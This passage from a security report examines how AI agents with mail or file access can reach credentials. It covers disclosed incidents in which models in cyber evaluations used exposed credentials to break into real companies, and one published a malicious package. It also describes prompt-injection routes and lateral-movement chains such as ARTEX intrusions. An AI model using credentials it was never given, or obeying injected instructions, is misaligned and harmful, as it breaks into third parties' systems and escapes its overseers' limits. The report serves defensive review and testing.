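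To recover an account, LinkedIn asked for the emailed code and then for the second factor, if the account had one. Google was stricter, requiring access to both the phone and the email address if the account used text messages as its second factor and the request came from an unfamiliar browser. The researchers ran these tests between October 2021 and February 2023, so the services may have changed their procedures since then.

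In *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) examined 111 top-ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025, leaving optional second factors switched off. Four websites had no separate reset process and instead emailed users a link that opened a logged-in session. Of the 109 websites where the researchers analysed a reset, 51 logged the user in automatically afterwards.

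On 80 of 96 websites, a logged-in user had to enter the current password before changing it. Someone with only a stolen session cookie would therefore often be unable to change the password, but someone who could read the reset email could set a new one. The account owner might not find out promptly, because 45 of the 109 websites sent no notice after a reset.

Neither study gives the share of all services that accept email or text alone for account recovery. Büttner and colleagues cite earlier research on 239 popular services, most of which used email or phone verification, but that doesn't show how many also required something else. A reviewer can learn more by starting a password reset for each important account from an unfamiliar browser, noting what the service asks for, and stopping before the password changes.

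The mailbox can help list those accounts. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building a user's account access graph from data that include their email archive. An attacker who steers an email assistant could use the same archive to find accounts to target.

Old text messages can also give access without anyone making a new request. For *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 33 million texts from public websites that display messages sent to disposable phone numbers. They opened the links in these messages at least a year after the messages arrived. At 177 services, the link worked as a bearer credential, so anyone who had it could see personal information.

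Of these services, 14 let a visitor change personal records, five gave access to the account, and one allowed both. The researchers saw these options but submitted no forms. The links covered 10,903 web domains, which suggests such services are a small minority. But people probably don't give disposable numbers to their bank or doctor, so the sample may underrepresent the most sensitive services.

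### What a read-only mail permission excludes

Gmail's gmail.readonly permission and Microsoft's Mail.Read permission let a program read messages but not send, change or delete them. An assistant with only one of these permissions can't write to people in the owner's name, delete a password reset message before the owner sees it, or set up a rule that forwards future mail to someone else. But it can still read messages that contain password reset links, sign-in links or codes.

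Both providers also have a narrower permission, called gmail.metadata and Mail.ReadBasic respectively, which covers details such as the sender and subject but not the body of the message. An assistant with this permission can sort mail but can't summarise it or see links in the body. It may still see codes, because *SoK* (2024), a review of web authentication, reports that prominent websites including Google and Facebook have put them in the header or preview text of their emails.

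On an Android phone, the permission to read text messages covers all of them, including codes from a bank. *SoK* notes that phones typically show codes on the lock screen, so an assistant with access to notifications or screenshots may not need that permission to see them. Some computers also keep a copy of the phone's messages in a file that an agent with a file reader might open.

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion at Microsoft

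Mail archives also contain credentials that people have sent each other. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into an old test account at the company. The US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that the group got in by trying common passwords, then read the mail of a very small percentage of the company's corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff.

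Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how the intruders got from the test account to the mail:

1. The test account had no second factor, so the guessed password was enough.
2. From there, they took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. They created further applications and a new user account to approve them.
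4. They used the old application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which allows access to mailboxes.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or production systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) reported, the group was using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. It was also trying to use secrets it had found, some of which customers and Microsoft had shared by email.

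On 2 April, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, to federal agencies whose correspondence the group had taken. It required them to reset any credentials known or suspected to be compromised and to check login records for misuse. The agencies also had until 30 April to identify the full content of their mail with the compromised accounts and assess the damage. When CISA (2024) made the directive public on 11 April, it warned that other organisations might be affected too. CISA has since retired the directive because it considers the objectives achieved, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026).

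The intruders' role gave them more than read access, but their later attempts relied on information in the messages, so an intruder with read-only access to the same mail could have made them too. Microsoft and CISA don't say how many of the secrets worked. They also don't report that the group requested password resets, so the case is evidence about credentials left in old mail rather than about account recovery.

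A company can search its mail for passwords and keys before it connects an assistant. It should also check how many mailboxes the assistant can open. Microsoft recommends an access control in Exchange Online, its mail service, that limits an application to the mailboxes it needs. Microsoft also warns that an application with offline access can keep working without two-factor authentication, so adding a second factor to the mailbox doesn't restrict an assistant that already has offline access.

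### Remedies and what they cost

**Passkeys and second factors.** A passkey replaces the password with a private key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. Its signature works only for the genuine website, and there is no code to read in a message. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords instead of replacing them. The passkey is then one more way to sign in, and someone who can read the user's email can still reset the password. To prevent this, the service must let the user turn off recovery by email or require something in addition to email access, as LinkedIn does for accounts with a second factor.

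The drawback is that the owner is more likely to get locked out. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that passkeys tied to one device don't offer easy recovery if that device is lost. Synced passkeys, which a cloud service copies to the user's other devices, are supposed to reduce this risk. But they make the cloud account more important, so a reviewer should check how that account can be recovered. A spare hardware key or printed recovery codes can help, provided the agent can't read a photograph or scan of the codes.

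**Filtering security messages.** A program between the mailbox and the agent can withhold messages that look like password resets, login codes or sign-in links. It has to filter each message before the agent reads it, because an agent told to ignore a code has already received it. A filter that looks for words such as "password" will miss some messages, including those in other languages and those with private links like the ones Danish and colleagues studied. Withholding every message with an unfamiliar link is stricter, but will also hide invitations, invoices and delivery notices.

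A simpler option is to delay the agent's access to all new mail by a few hours. Most codes and many reset links will have expired by the time the agent sees them, whatever their wording. The agent can still search and summarise older mail, but it won't see that a meeting moved ten minutes ago. The delay also doesn't protect links that stay valid for a year or passwords in old messages.

**A separate recovery address.** The owner can have important accounts send their security messages to an address that the agent can't read. In the household example, changing the address for just the notes app and document storage would also protect the cameras and the bank. A reader of the old inbox and texts could then open three accounts instead of seven.

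The new address has to replace the old one, because a service may still accept the old one for recovery if both are on the account. LinkedIn let Büttner and colleagues use either the primary or the secondary address. The new mailbox also must not forward its messages to the old one. The main drawback is that the owner has to remember and maintain an address they seldom use. *SoK* cites a 2018 report from Google that 10 per cent of users fail email or text checks, for instance because they no longer have access to the recovery address.

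People may also be reluctant to make such changes. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) studied the account setups of 20 people and found that usability and privacy concerns kept participants from improving their security.

**Limiting access by label or sender.** An assistant that books travel may need only messages labelled "travel" or sent by a few airlines. Gmail's read permission covers the whole mailbox, so the owner needs a separate program to enforce such a limit. A rule in the agent's instructions isn't enough, because the agent could still read everything else. Even with a limit by sender, the agent may be able to read an airline's password resets, since the airline may send them from the same address as its tickets.

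The owner can instead give the agent its own mailbox and forward only selected messages to it. The agent then can't open any other messages, and in a company, Exchange Online can limit the agent to that mailbox. But the agent also can't search years of old correspondence, and it will miss messages from a new hotel or airline until someone updates the forwarding rules.

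## Whether agents use the credentials they find

An agent that can read a powerful key may never use it, so a reviewer who has worked out an agent's effective authority will also want to know how likely the agent is to use that authority. Tests and incidents from 2026 offer some evidence. Most involved security exercises, and several involved models running without some of their usual safeguards, so they are less informative about ordinary office work.

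### Reading, recognising and using

News stories about agents and secrets often merge four different events. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's test site shows the wrong prices:

- Reading: the agent opens a settings file, and the password in it enters the context.
- Recognition: the agent treats the string as a credential, for instance by warning the developer about it.
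- Use within the task: the agent logs in to the test database with the password that the developer put in the settings for that purpose.
- Unauthorised use: the agent finds a key to the live shop in an old backup folder and logs in with it, although nobody said it could.

Reading a credential, recognising it and using it each require different evidence. A transcript that contains the password proves that the agent read it, and what the agent writes or does next may show that it recognised what it had read. Proving use requires a record of the login, either from the agent's tool calls or from the service. Whether the use was authorised depends on what the agent's user and the credential's owner had agreed to, which many companies have not written down.

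An unauthorised login can still serve the assigned task. In the example, the agent might open the live shop only to compare its prices with the test site's, which is what the developer wanted to know.

An agent can pass on a secret without recognising it, by quoting a whole settings file that contains it. It can also use a credential without reading it, by running a command-line program that has a saved login and sends the credential automatically.

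### GitGuardian's nine planted credentials

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* describes GitGuardian's test of how well an agent finds secrets. The researchers planted nine credentials in the configuration files, older commits and side branches (parallel versions of the code) of a simulated GitHub repository. They then ran an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). This build had no secrets scanner. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

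In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. It used Git and grep, an ordinary program for searching text. One of the planted credentials, a key for Amazon's cloud, was deleted in the commit after it was added, but the agent recovered it from the repository's history.

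The test is good evidence that the model read and recognised the credentials, but the model declined to use any of them, so the test doesn't show use, authorised or not.

The agent looked for credentials without a specific request, which is not very surprising because leaked secrets are among the first things a human expert would look for when assessing a repository's security. An agent asked to fix a page layout might not search for credentials at all.

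Help Net Security does not name the model or give the number of runs. The result also excludes any runs in which the agent did not investigate, so the success rate over all runs may be lower.

An agent with only a file reader would probably have found fewer credentials. Git stores old versions and side branches in compressed form, so reading them requires Git or another tool that can unpack them. The credentials in the current configuration files would have been just as easy to find. A dedicated scanner makes little difference, because only four of the about 45 attack-agent frameworks that GitGuardian catalogued came with one.

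A reviewer shouldn't rely much on the model's refusal. ARTEX works with different models, and in a case Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, an agent running on ARTEX signed in with a secret it had found on GitHub. In GitGuardian's test, the model declined to use the credentials the agent had found, but they were already in its context, so anyone who could read the transcript could have used them.

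### OpenAI's disclosure about four accounts

Stronger evidence of unauthorised use comes from security tests at three AI companies, in which models reached real systems on the internet that were not part of the tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while working on a benchmark of cyberattack skills. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the models had also found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage the attack, and another to store data. They only read from the other two accounts, and OpenAI says these did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

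The use was unauthorised in all four cases, because a person who exposes a key by mistake hasn't given strangers permission to log in. In the first two cases, reading the credentials gave the models the ability to store data in other people's accounts and send traffic through them.

The conditions were very different from those of an office assistant. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks, left out the classifiers that block such activity in its products, and prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests the models were trying to get the benchmark's solutions, so they were pursuing the assigned goal by means nobody had permitted.

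OpenAI says agents used exposed credentials in a small number of cases, including a few accounts in other evaluations. It doesn't say how many runs it reviewed, so the disclosure doesn't show how often this happens.

### Google's confirmation about three companies

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, during tests by Irregular, a firm that assesses AI models' security skills for their developers. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

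Accounts of how Gemini got in differ slightly. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* cites Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that in two cases Gemini searched the web for the name of the company in its task, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to access more systems. In the remaining case, she said, it guessed a password.

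Adkins's statement to the news agency AFP was less specific and didn't mention repositories. According to Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026), she said Gemini had come across public information on the web and had guessed login details for sites it took to be part of the test. Google has clearly confirmed the three entries, but the claim that two of them relied on published credentials comes from press reports of what Google said.

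Adkins also said the model stopped in all three cases. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google said the model stopped once it realised the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Gemini had already logged in by then, so stopping may have limited the harm but didn't prevent the unauthorised use.

Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which researchers report security weaknesses to the organisations concerned. The comparison is generous to Google, because a company that offers a bug bounty invites researchers to look and usually sets rules for them, whereas these three companies had not invited Gemini.

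Neither Google nor Irregular said which version of Gemini was involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to "a few interactions" with its test environments that led models to take offensive actions in the real world, without giving a rate.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

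All six runs, which involved three models, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise to Claude as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look.

| Model | What it did with credentials | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Extracted application and infrastructure credentials from a company's systems | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
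| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Collected a security company's credentials through a malicious software package, then used them to reach more of its systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model, one run | Read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left exposed | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Only the Mythos 5 run clearly shows a model taking credentials and then using them. The Opus 4.7 runs extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they used the credentials to get in. Anthropic lists reading the exposed credentials among the techniques the research model used to break into the application, which suggests that the model used them.

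Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude uses credentials that nobody gave it, because many of the runs may have contained no such credential. The count also includes only access to real organisations, so it would omit a run in which Claude used a stray password inside the simulation.

The comparison between models is also weak evidence. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But it warns against firm conclusions, because the models faced different scenarios and this was not a controlled experiment. Even if a model's age made no difference and exactly one of the three stopped, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the newest.

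These models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. If so, the products are less dangerous than the six runs would suggest, but the runs still matter to a company that runs a model without such safeguards.

The incidents also suggest two circumstances in which an ordinary agent might misuse a credential. One is when the agent mistakes what belongs to the task. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt had ruled out anything else. A coding agent that finds a token in a project folder may likewise assume, often correctly, that the token is there for it to use.

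The other is a blocked task. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the fictional target. An office agent could be in a similar position if its own login fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file.

Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A company can take this precaution by telling its agent which systems and credentials it may use, and what to do if they don't work. This takes little effort and should prevent some honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading the other credentials.

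### What a useful rate would count

Ideally, a reviewer would know the chance that an agent doing ordinary work will use a live credential that it has read but has no permission to use. Estimating this requires counting the runs in which an agent read such a credential, and how many of those runs included its use. The incidents above don't provide these numbers.

Reported incidents probably undercount how often agents use the credentials they find. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could contact had noticed the intrusion. A login with a valid credential looks like normal activity, so the owner may never find out about it.

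Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and other researchers publish benchmarks. A rate of credential use from either source is useful only if the test resembled the planned work. A reviewer should check whether the task was an attack exercise, whether the usual safeguards were on, whether the instructions prohibited using the credential, and whether the agent could finish without it. The reviewer should also check whether the rate includes failed logins, because an agent that tries a key that no longer works has still attempted unauthorised use.

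A company can also test its own agent:

1. Set up a dummy service that contains nothing of value and records every attempt to log in.
2. Put a credential for it where real ones tend to be, such as an old settings file that the task doesn't require.
3. Give the agent ordinary tasks, including some that it can't finish with the access it has.
4. Check the full transcript of each run and the service's records, and count reading, recognition and use separately.

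The agent's final answer is not enough to count how often it uses the planted credential, because it could log in, get the information it needed and report only the result. If the agent is read-only and cannot present a credential, the test should instead count how often it reveals the credential to someone who can.

A small test can give false reassurance. If an agent never uses the planted credential in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as almost 10 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). After 300 runs without a use, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one unauthorised use in 100 similar tasks, if the tasks are independent. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

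Agents' behaviour can vary a great deal even when the model stays the same. Okta, which sells login-management software, tried to get agents to give away sensitive data. Okta's *Phishing the agent* reports that safety guardrails worked in some cases, but in others agents revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files. One agent refused to explain how a session token was stored, then explained it when the tester pointed out that the information was already public. The explanation was harmless, but the reversal shows that a refusal can depend on the wording of the latest message.

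### How prompt injection gets around a well-behaved model

Whether a model declines to use a key depends partly on what its context indicates about the task and who is asking. Prompt injection lets an attacker change that context.

An attacker could open an issue in a project where an agent sorts bug reports, and hide instructions in it. The hidden text could claim that the key in the settings file belongs to a test account and that the maintainers want the agent to confirm it still works. An agent that would refuse a plain request to steal a key might comply, because developers often ask for such checks for good reasons.

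In Anthropic's incidents, a false statement that there was no internet access was enough to make Claude treat real companies as fictional. Nobody had meant to deceive Claude, but an attacker could make such a statement deliberately.

The attacker may not need the agent to use the key. If the agent leaks it, as in the Comment and Control demonstrations, the attacker can use it with ordinary software, which has no safety training, so the agent's own reluctance to log in offers no protection.

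A model that resists one message from an attacker will probably resist a similar one, but the attacker can keep rewording the message and can practise on another copy of the same agent. A reviewer therefore can't use a low rate of misuse in ordinary runs to predict how the agent will behave under attack.

Attackers can also take control of the software around the model. A commentary in SC Media describes BragJack, an attack on AI assistants in browsers that the researcher Gal Weizman demonstrated. A malicious browser extension rewrote traffic that the assistant trusted, so the assistant followed the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack worked in Chrome, Edge and three other products, and in some of them an attacker might be able to access files or browser data.

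BragJack works only if the victim has a hostile extension installed, so it is harder to carry out than sending an email with hidden text. Google and Microsoft have fixed the problem in their browsers, and the commentary says BragJack has not been seen in real attacks.

### Poor credential hygiene or a new risk

The commentary in SC Media argues that the Gemini incidents are mainly about owners leaving credentials in the wrong places and not revoking them. It notes that in two of the three cases, Gemini used a working credential from a public repository, as any person could have done. It concludes that companies should ask how many credentials in their repositories still work, instead of whether an AI model could hack them.

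GitGuardian's data support this view. More than 64 per cent of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. If the owners had revoked the credentials that Gemini found, the logins would have failed regardless of how the model behaved. A company can also control its own credential hygiene, but not the behaviour of other people's agents.

Gemini guessed the password and didn't have to read any credential to get in, so this case needs a different remedy, such as a limit on login attempts.

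Poor security practices explain why the credentials worked, but not why the models looked for them and tried them. An employee who finds another company's password usually has no reason to use it, and might be fired or prosecuted for it. Many exposed credentials have probably gone unused because few people looked for them and even fewer were willing to log in.

The Anthropic incidents show that a model may go to greater lengths to complete a test exercise than most people would. Mythos 5 needed an account with PyPI, the Python package registry, to publish its malicious package. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one without success. It then found an email provider it could use and carried on. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets.

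A simple calculation shows how the two views fit together:

```
expected unauthorised uses =
    live secrets within reach
    × chance of finding each one
    × chance that the finder uses it
```

Suppose 20 live secrets are within reach, and anyone who finds one has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it. If an employee doing ordinary work has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each secret, the expected number of unauthorised uses is 20 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.002. For an agent that finds eight in nine of the secrets, the expected number is about 0.18. Revoking 18 of the 20 secrets reduces the agent's number to about 0.018, which is still about nine times the employee's number with all 20 secrets live.

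The eight-in-nine rate is the only figure in the calculation that comes from a test. That test was a security assessment, so an agent doing other work would probably find fewer secrets. Still, the calculation shows that the hygiene argument recommends the right remedy but doesn't fully account for the risk. Revoking secrets helps no matter who might find them, but a company can safely leave fewer live secrets within agents' reach as agents search more thoroughly.

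A company can't revoke every secret because, as GitGuardian points out, agents need some working credentials to be useful. It can reduce the risk from those credentials only by keeping them out of the agent's reach or limiting what they permit.

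## How one found credential leads to others

A credential that permits little may lead to one that permits much more. Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system or account to others, often with credentials found along the way. The effective-authority procedure traces these routes on paper, and several intrusions in 2025 and 2026 show how quickly someone can follow them in a live system.

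### The sequence and its names

Most accounts of lateral movement describe the same cycle:

1. Sign in with the credential.
2. List what its identity may see and do.
3. Look for further credentials in everything that identity can open.
4. Sign in with those, and start again.

Many security teams label these steps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. "Unsecured Credentials" covers searching for badly stored secrets, including passwords in files, command histories, private keys and chat messages. "Valid Accounts" covers signing in with a real credential. Microsoft (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-2949 tricked chosen employees into giving up their logins, then moved on to the company's cloud systems. Hive Pro's *Inside Storm-2949’s Cloud Takeover Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365 and Azure* lists Valid Accounts as a way the group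 first got in. If an incident report contains both labels, the intruder probably reached more than the first account.

An agent with read access to a cloud account may be able to list permissions and search for credentials, because both mostly involve reading. The other steps require a way to present the credential.

An agent can also gain access to other identities without finding a stored secret. If it is allowed to create keys for other users, it can make one. If it is allowed to edit a program that runs under a more powerful identity, it can make that program do things the agent is not allowed to do itself. A reviewer who lists only the secrets an agent can read will miss these routes.

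### Why valid sign-ins raise few alarms

GitGuardian, in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), points out that a valid credential produces a valid sign-in, and the traffic that follows looks like normal application activity. Alarms for failed logins don't go off. Application credentials are especially hard to monitor because programs sign in day and night, usually without a second factor, and no employee gets an unexpected prompt on their phone.

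A campaign in October 2026 allows a direct comparison between guessing passwords and using stolen credentials. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework from GitGuardian's experiment with planted credentials. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts and failed every time, in more than 151,000 attempts. Account lockouts stopped almost 98 per cent of the attempts. Using four of the credentials stolen from cloud applications of the software company ConnectWise, the agents signed in to customers' Microsoft 365 environments more than 200 times in under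 four minutes.

An intruder can still attract attention after signing in. ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may not.

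A reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone would get an alert if a familiar identity did something new, such as a backup program listing user accounts. The reviewer should also ask whether the response is automatic, because a fast intruder may finish before a person reads the alert.

### From a GitHub search to a key vault in five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agentic AI tool, to search GitHub for application secrets, which let a program sign in to Microsoft's cloud under its own identity. In the fastest case, the agent found a secret in a public repository and used it to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys for their other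 systems.

Help Net Security adds that a batch of requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the correct version.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is a single observation, not an average. Google reported a slower intrusion, in which attackers got from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Microsoft says only that some of Storm-0940's attacks reached privileged access in less than three hours.

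Microsoft is cautious about how far the agent acted alone. According to Infobae, it calls the failed and corrected requests consistent with adaptive problem-solving, and says that such tools need less direct intervention from their operators. GitGuardian goes further, claiming that the agent needed no human help. Microsoft's wording fits the evidence better, because a skilled person could also correct a version number in 28 seconds. In a different ARTEX campaign, the security company CrowdStrike found that a human operator had steered the agents at key decision points.

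The route was short because the application could read the vault. Attackers could then repeat the cycle with each secret in the vault. Help Net Security reports that attackers in these campaigns also took storage keys and keys for AI services. A company that finds a leaked application secret should therefore identify every vault entry the application could read and work out what each one gives access to.

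### From a storage bucket to administrator rights

The security company Sysdig recorded a longer chain on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who found working keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, in public storage buckets (online folders) that held reference data for AI models. The keys belonged to a user with general read-only access, limited access to Amazon's AI service, and permission to update functions, small programs that the cloud runs on request.

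The intruder used the read-only policy to survey at least ten services, including the one that stores secrets. The intruder then tried to take on roles with administrator-like names and failed. But one function ran with administrator rights, and the intruder had permission to replace its code. After the intruder replaced the code three times, the function created a new key for an administrator and returned it as part of its normal output. The intruder got this key eight minutes after stealing the first ones.

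This took a combination of permissions. Read access helped the intruder find a target, and permission to update functions let them take control. A reviewer who saw only the policy's name, ReadOnlyAccess, would have badly underestimated what the user could do, because anyone who can edit a program that runs as an administrator effectively has administrator access.

The intruder used 19 identities over the whole intrusion, not just its first ten minutes. Brucato and Clark reach that figure by counting 14 sessions under six roles, plus five users. That makes 11 distinct roles and users, one of which the intruder had created. Using many identities made the activity harder to follow, as did a tool that changed the network address for each request. Having many identities also meant that closing one account would not have ended the intrusion.

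With administrator rights, the intruder read the stored secrets themselves, along with logs and the source code of functions.

Brucato and Clark say several signs suggest that the intruder used language models throughout. They think the speed, comments and thorough error handling of the function's code strongly suggest that a model wrote it. The intruder also tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim, such as 123456789012, and one script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. Models often invent details like these, which are good evidence that a model wrote some of the material but weaker evidence that it chose the steps. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* presents the use of language models as fact, but Sysdig's own wording is less certain.

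### Amazon's decoy

Amazon runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys that imitate systems attackers often target. One imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes what happened when an agent connected to it.

The agent asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, used the right one to take the planted credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine. Over 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions without a syntax error. It scheduled tasks that would preserve its access, listed storage buckets and user accounts, and requested a key for Amazon's AI service. It also tried five ways of removing the decoy's synthetic data, changing its method after each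 failure.

Amazon is moderately confident that the agent was autonomous. It argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the speed but could not have used tools it was not written to use. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that the tools had no public documentation.

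The timing only partly supports this argument. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the one before, which rules out a person typing each one. But the agent also paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy, and a person could have sent a new instruction in that time.

The case is evidence of how an agent behaves with a credential, but it can't show how often agents succeed, because everything this one reached was fake. The session may also be far from typical, since Amazon picked it from a network that records almost two billion interactions a day. The case does suggest that planted credentials make useful alarms, because no legitimate program has a reason to use one and an intruder may test it within seconds.

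Agents that work for defenders can start looking for keys too. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, told Computertrends that such an agent, given an impossible task, goes deeper into the problem and then tries absurd things, such as escaping its sandbox or searching for more keys. This is one engineer's observation rather than a measured rate, but it fits the incidents in which Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach a fictional target.

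### The Salesloft Drift intrusions

In August 2025, intruders read business records in bulk to search for credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group traced the thefts to Drift, a chat tool owned by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The intruders had stolen the OAuth tokens that made these connections work, so they could query the records as if they were Drift.

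From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders exported large amounts of data from many companies, including support cases in which a customer may have pasted a password or key while asking for help. They then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, the data-storage service. Google concluded that their main aim was to harvest credentials.

Google's researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, meaning that their Drift connections were exposed. The figure doesn't measure how many suffered a further intrusion with a key from their records. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

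Once the intruders had the Drift tokens, they only had to read data to find more credentials. A support assistant with access to old tickets can read the same kind of material, and searching it for strings that look like keys doesn't require AI.

Google found that the intruders had also reached beyond Salesforce, using tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company therefore needs a list of everything a supplier can access, including connections that staff set up for a trial and forgot, to judge how far a leak at that supplier reaches.

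### Identity snowballs and how to stop them

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied similar chains in large office networks. An attacker who controls one computer can often act as anyone logged in to it. If one of those people administers other computers, the attacker can take over those computers too, and the identities of everyone logged in to them. The researchers call this an identity snowball attack, because each round can add more identities to use in the next.

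Dunagan and colleagues represented the network as a graph, with computers, accounts and groups as points. Arrows showed which accounts were logged in to a computer, which groups they belonged to and which computers they administered. The researchers wanted to find the few arrows whose removal would break the most chains, whereas the take-grant model helps decide whether a particular user could ever acquire a particular right.

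Removing a single permission can close many routes from one credential to others. Suppose 30 developers each have a key that can read one shared settings file. The file contains the password of a deployment account, which can read the passwords of 20 services. There are then 30 × 20, or 600, routes from a developer's key to a service. Removing one developer's access to the file closes 20 of them, while removing the deployment account's permission to read the service passwords closes all 600. If the account needs three of the passwords, limiting it to those leaves 90 routes.

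In a real network, nobody can spot all such points by eye. Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a small set of arrows whose removal would separate large parts of the graph. People will need some of those arrows for their work, so the system proposes changes and an administrator accepts or rejects them. It then uses machine learning to estimate from these answers which other arrows the administrator would agree to remove, and calculates a new proposal.

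The researchers tested Heat-ray on data from an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It let administrators reduce the number of machines from which someone could launch a large-scale snowball attack by 96 per cent. This result describes routes in a graph of one organisation, and an attacker may need only one of the remaining machines, so the number of successful attacks wouldn't necessarily fall by 96 per cent.

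The same method would have helped in Sysdig's case. Limiting the leaked user's permission to update functions, or giving the function a less powerful role, would have blocked the route to administrator rights even if the keys had stayed in the public bucket, although the intruder could still have read a great deal. Brucato and Clark recommend both changes.

A graph of logins and group memberships has no arrow from a support ticket to the account whose password it contains. Reviewers who use such a graph to assess an agent have to add these arrows themselves.

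### Ranking credentials by what they reach

A company that finds 50 live credentials within an agent's reach can't deal with them all at once, and attackers have the same problem with stolen credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an Amazon report on campaigns in October and November 2026. In one campaign, operators told their agents to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

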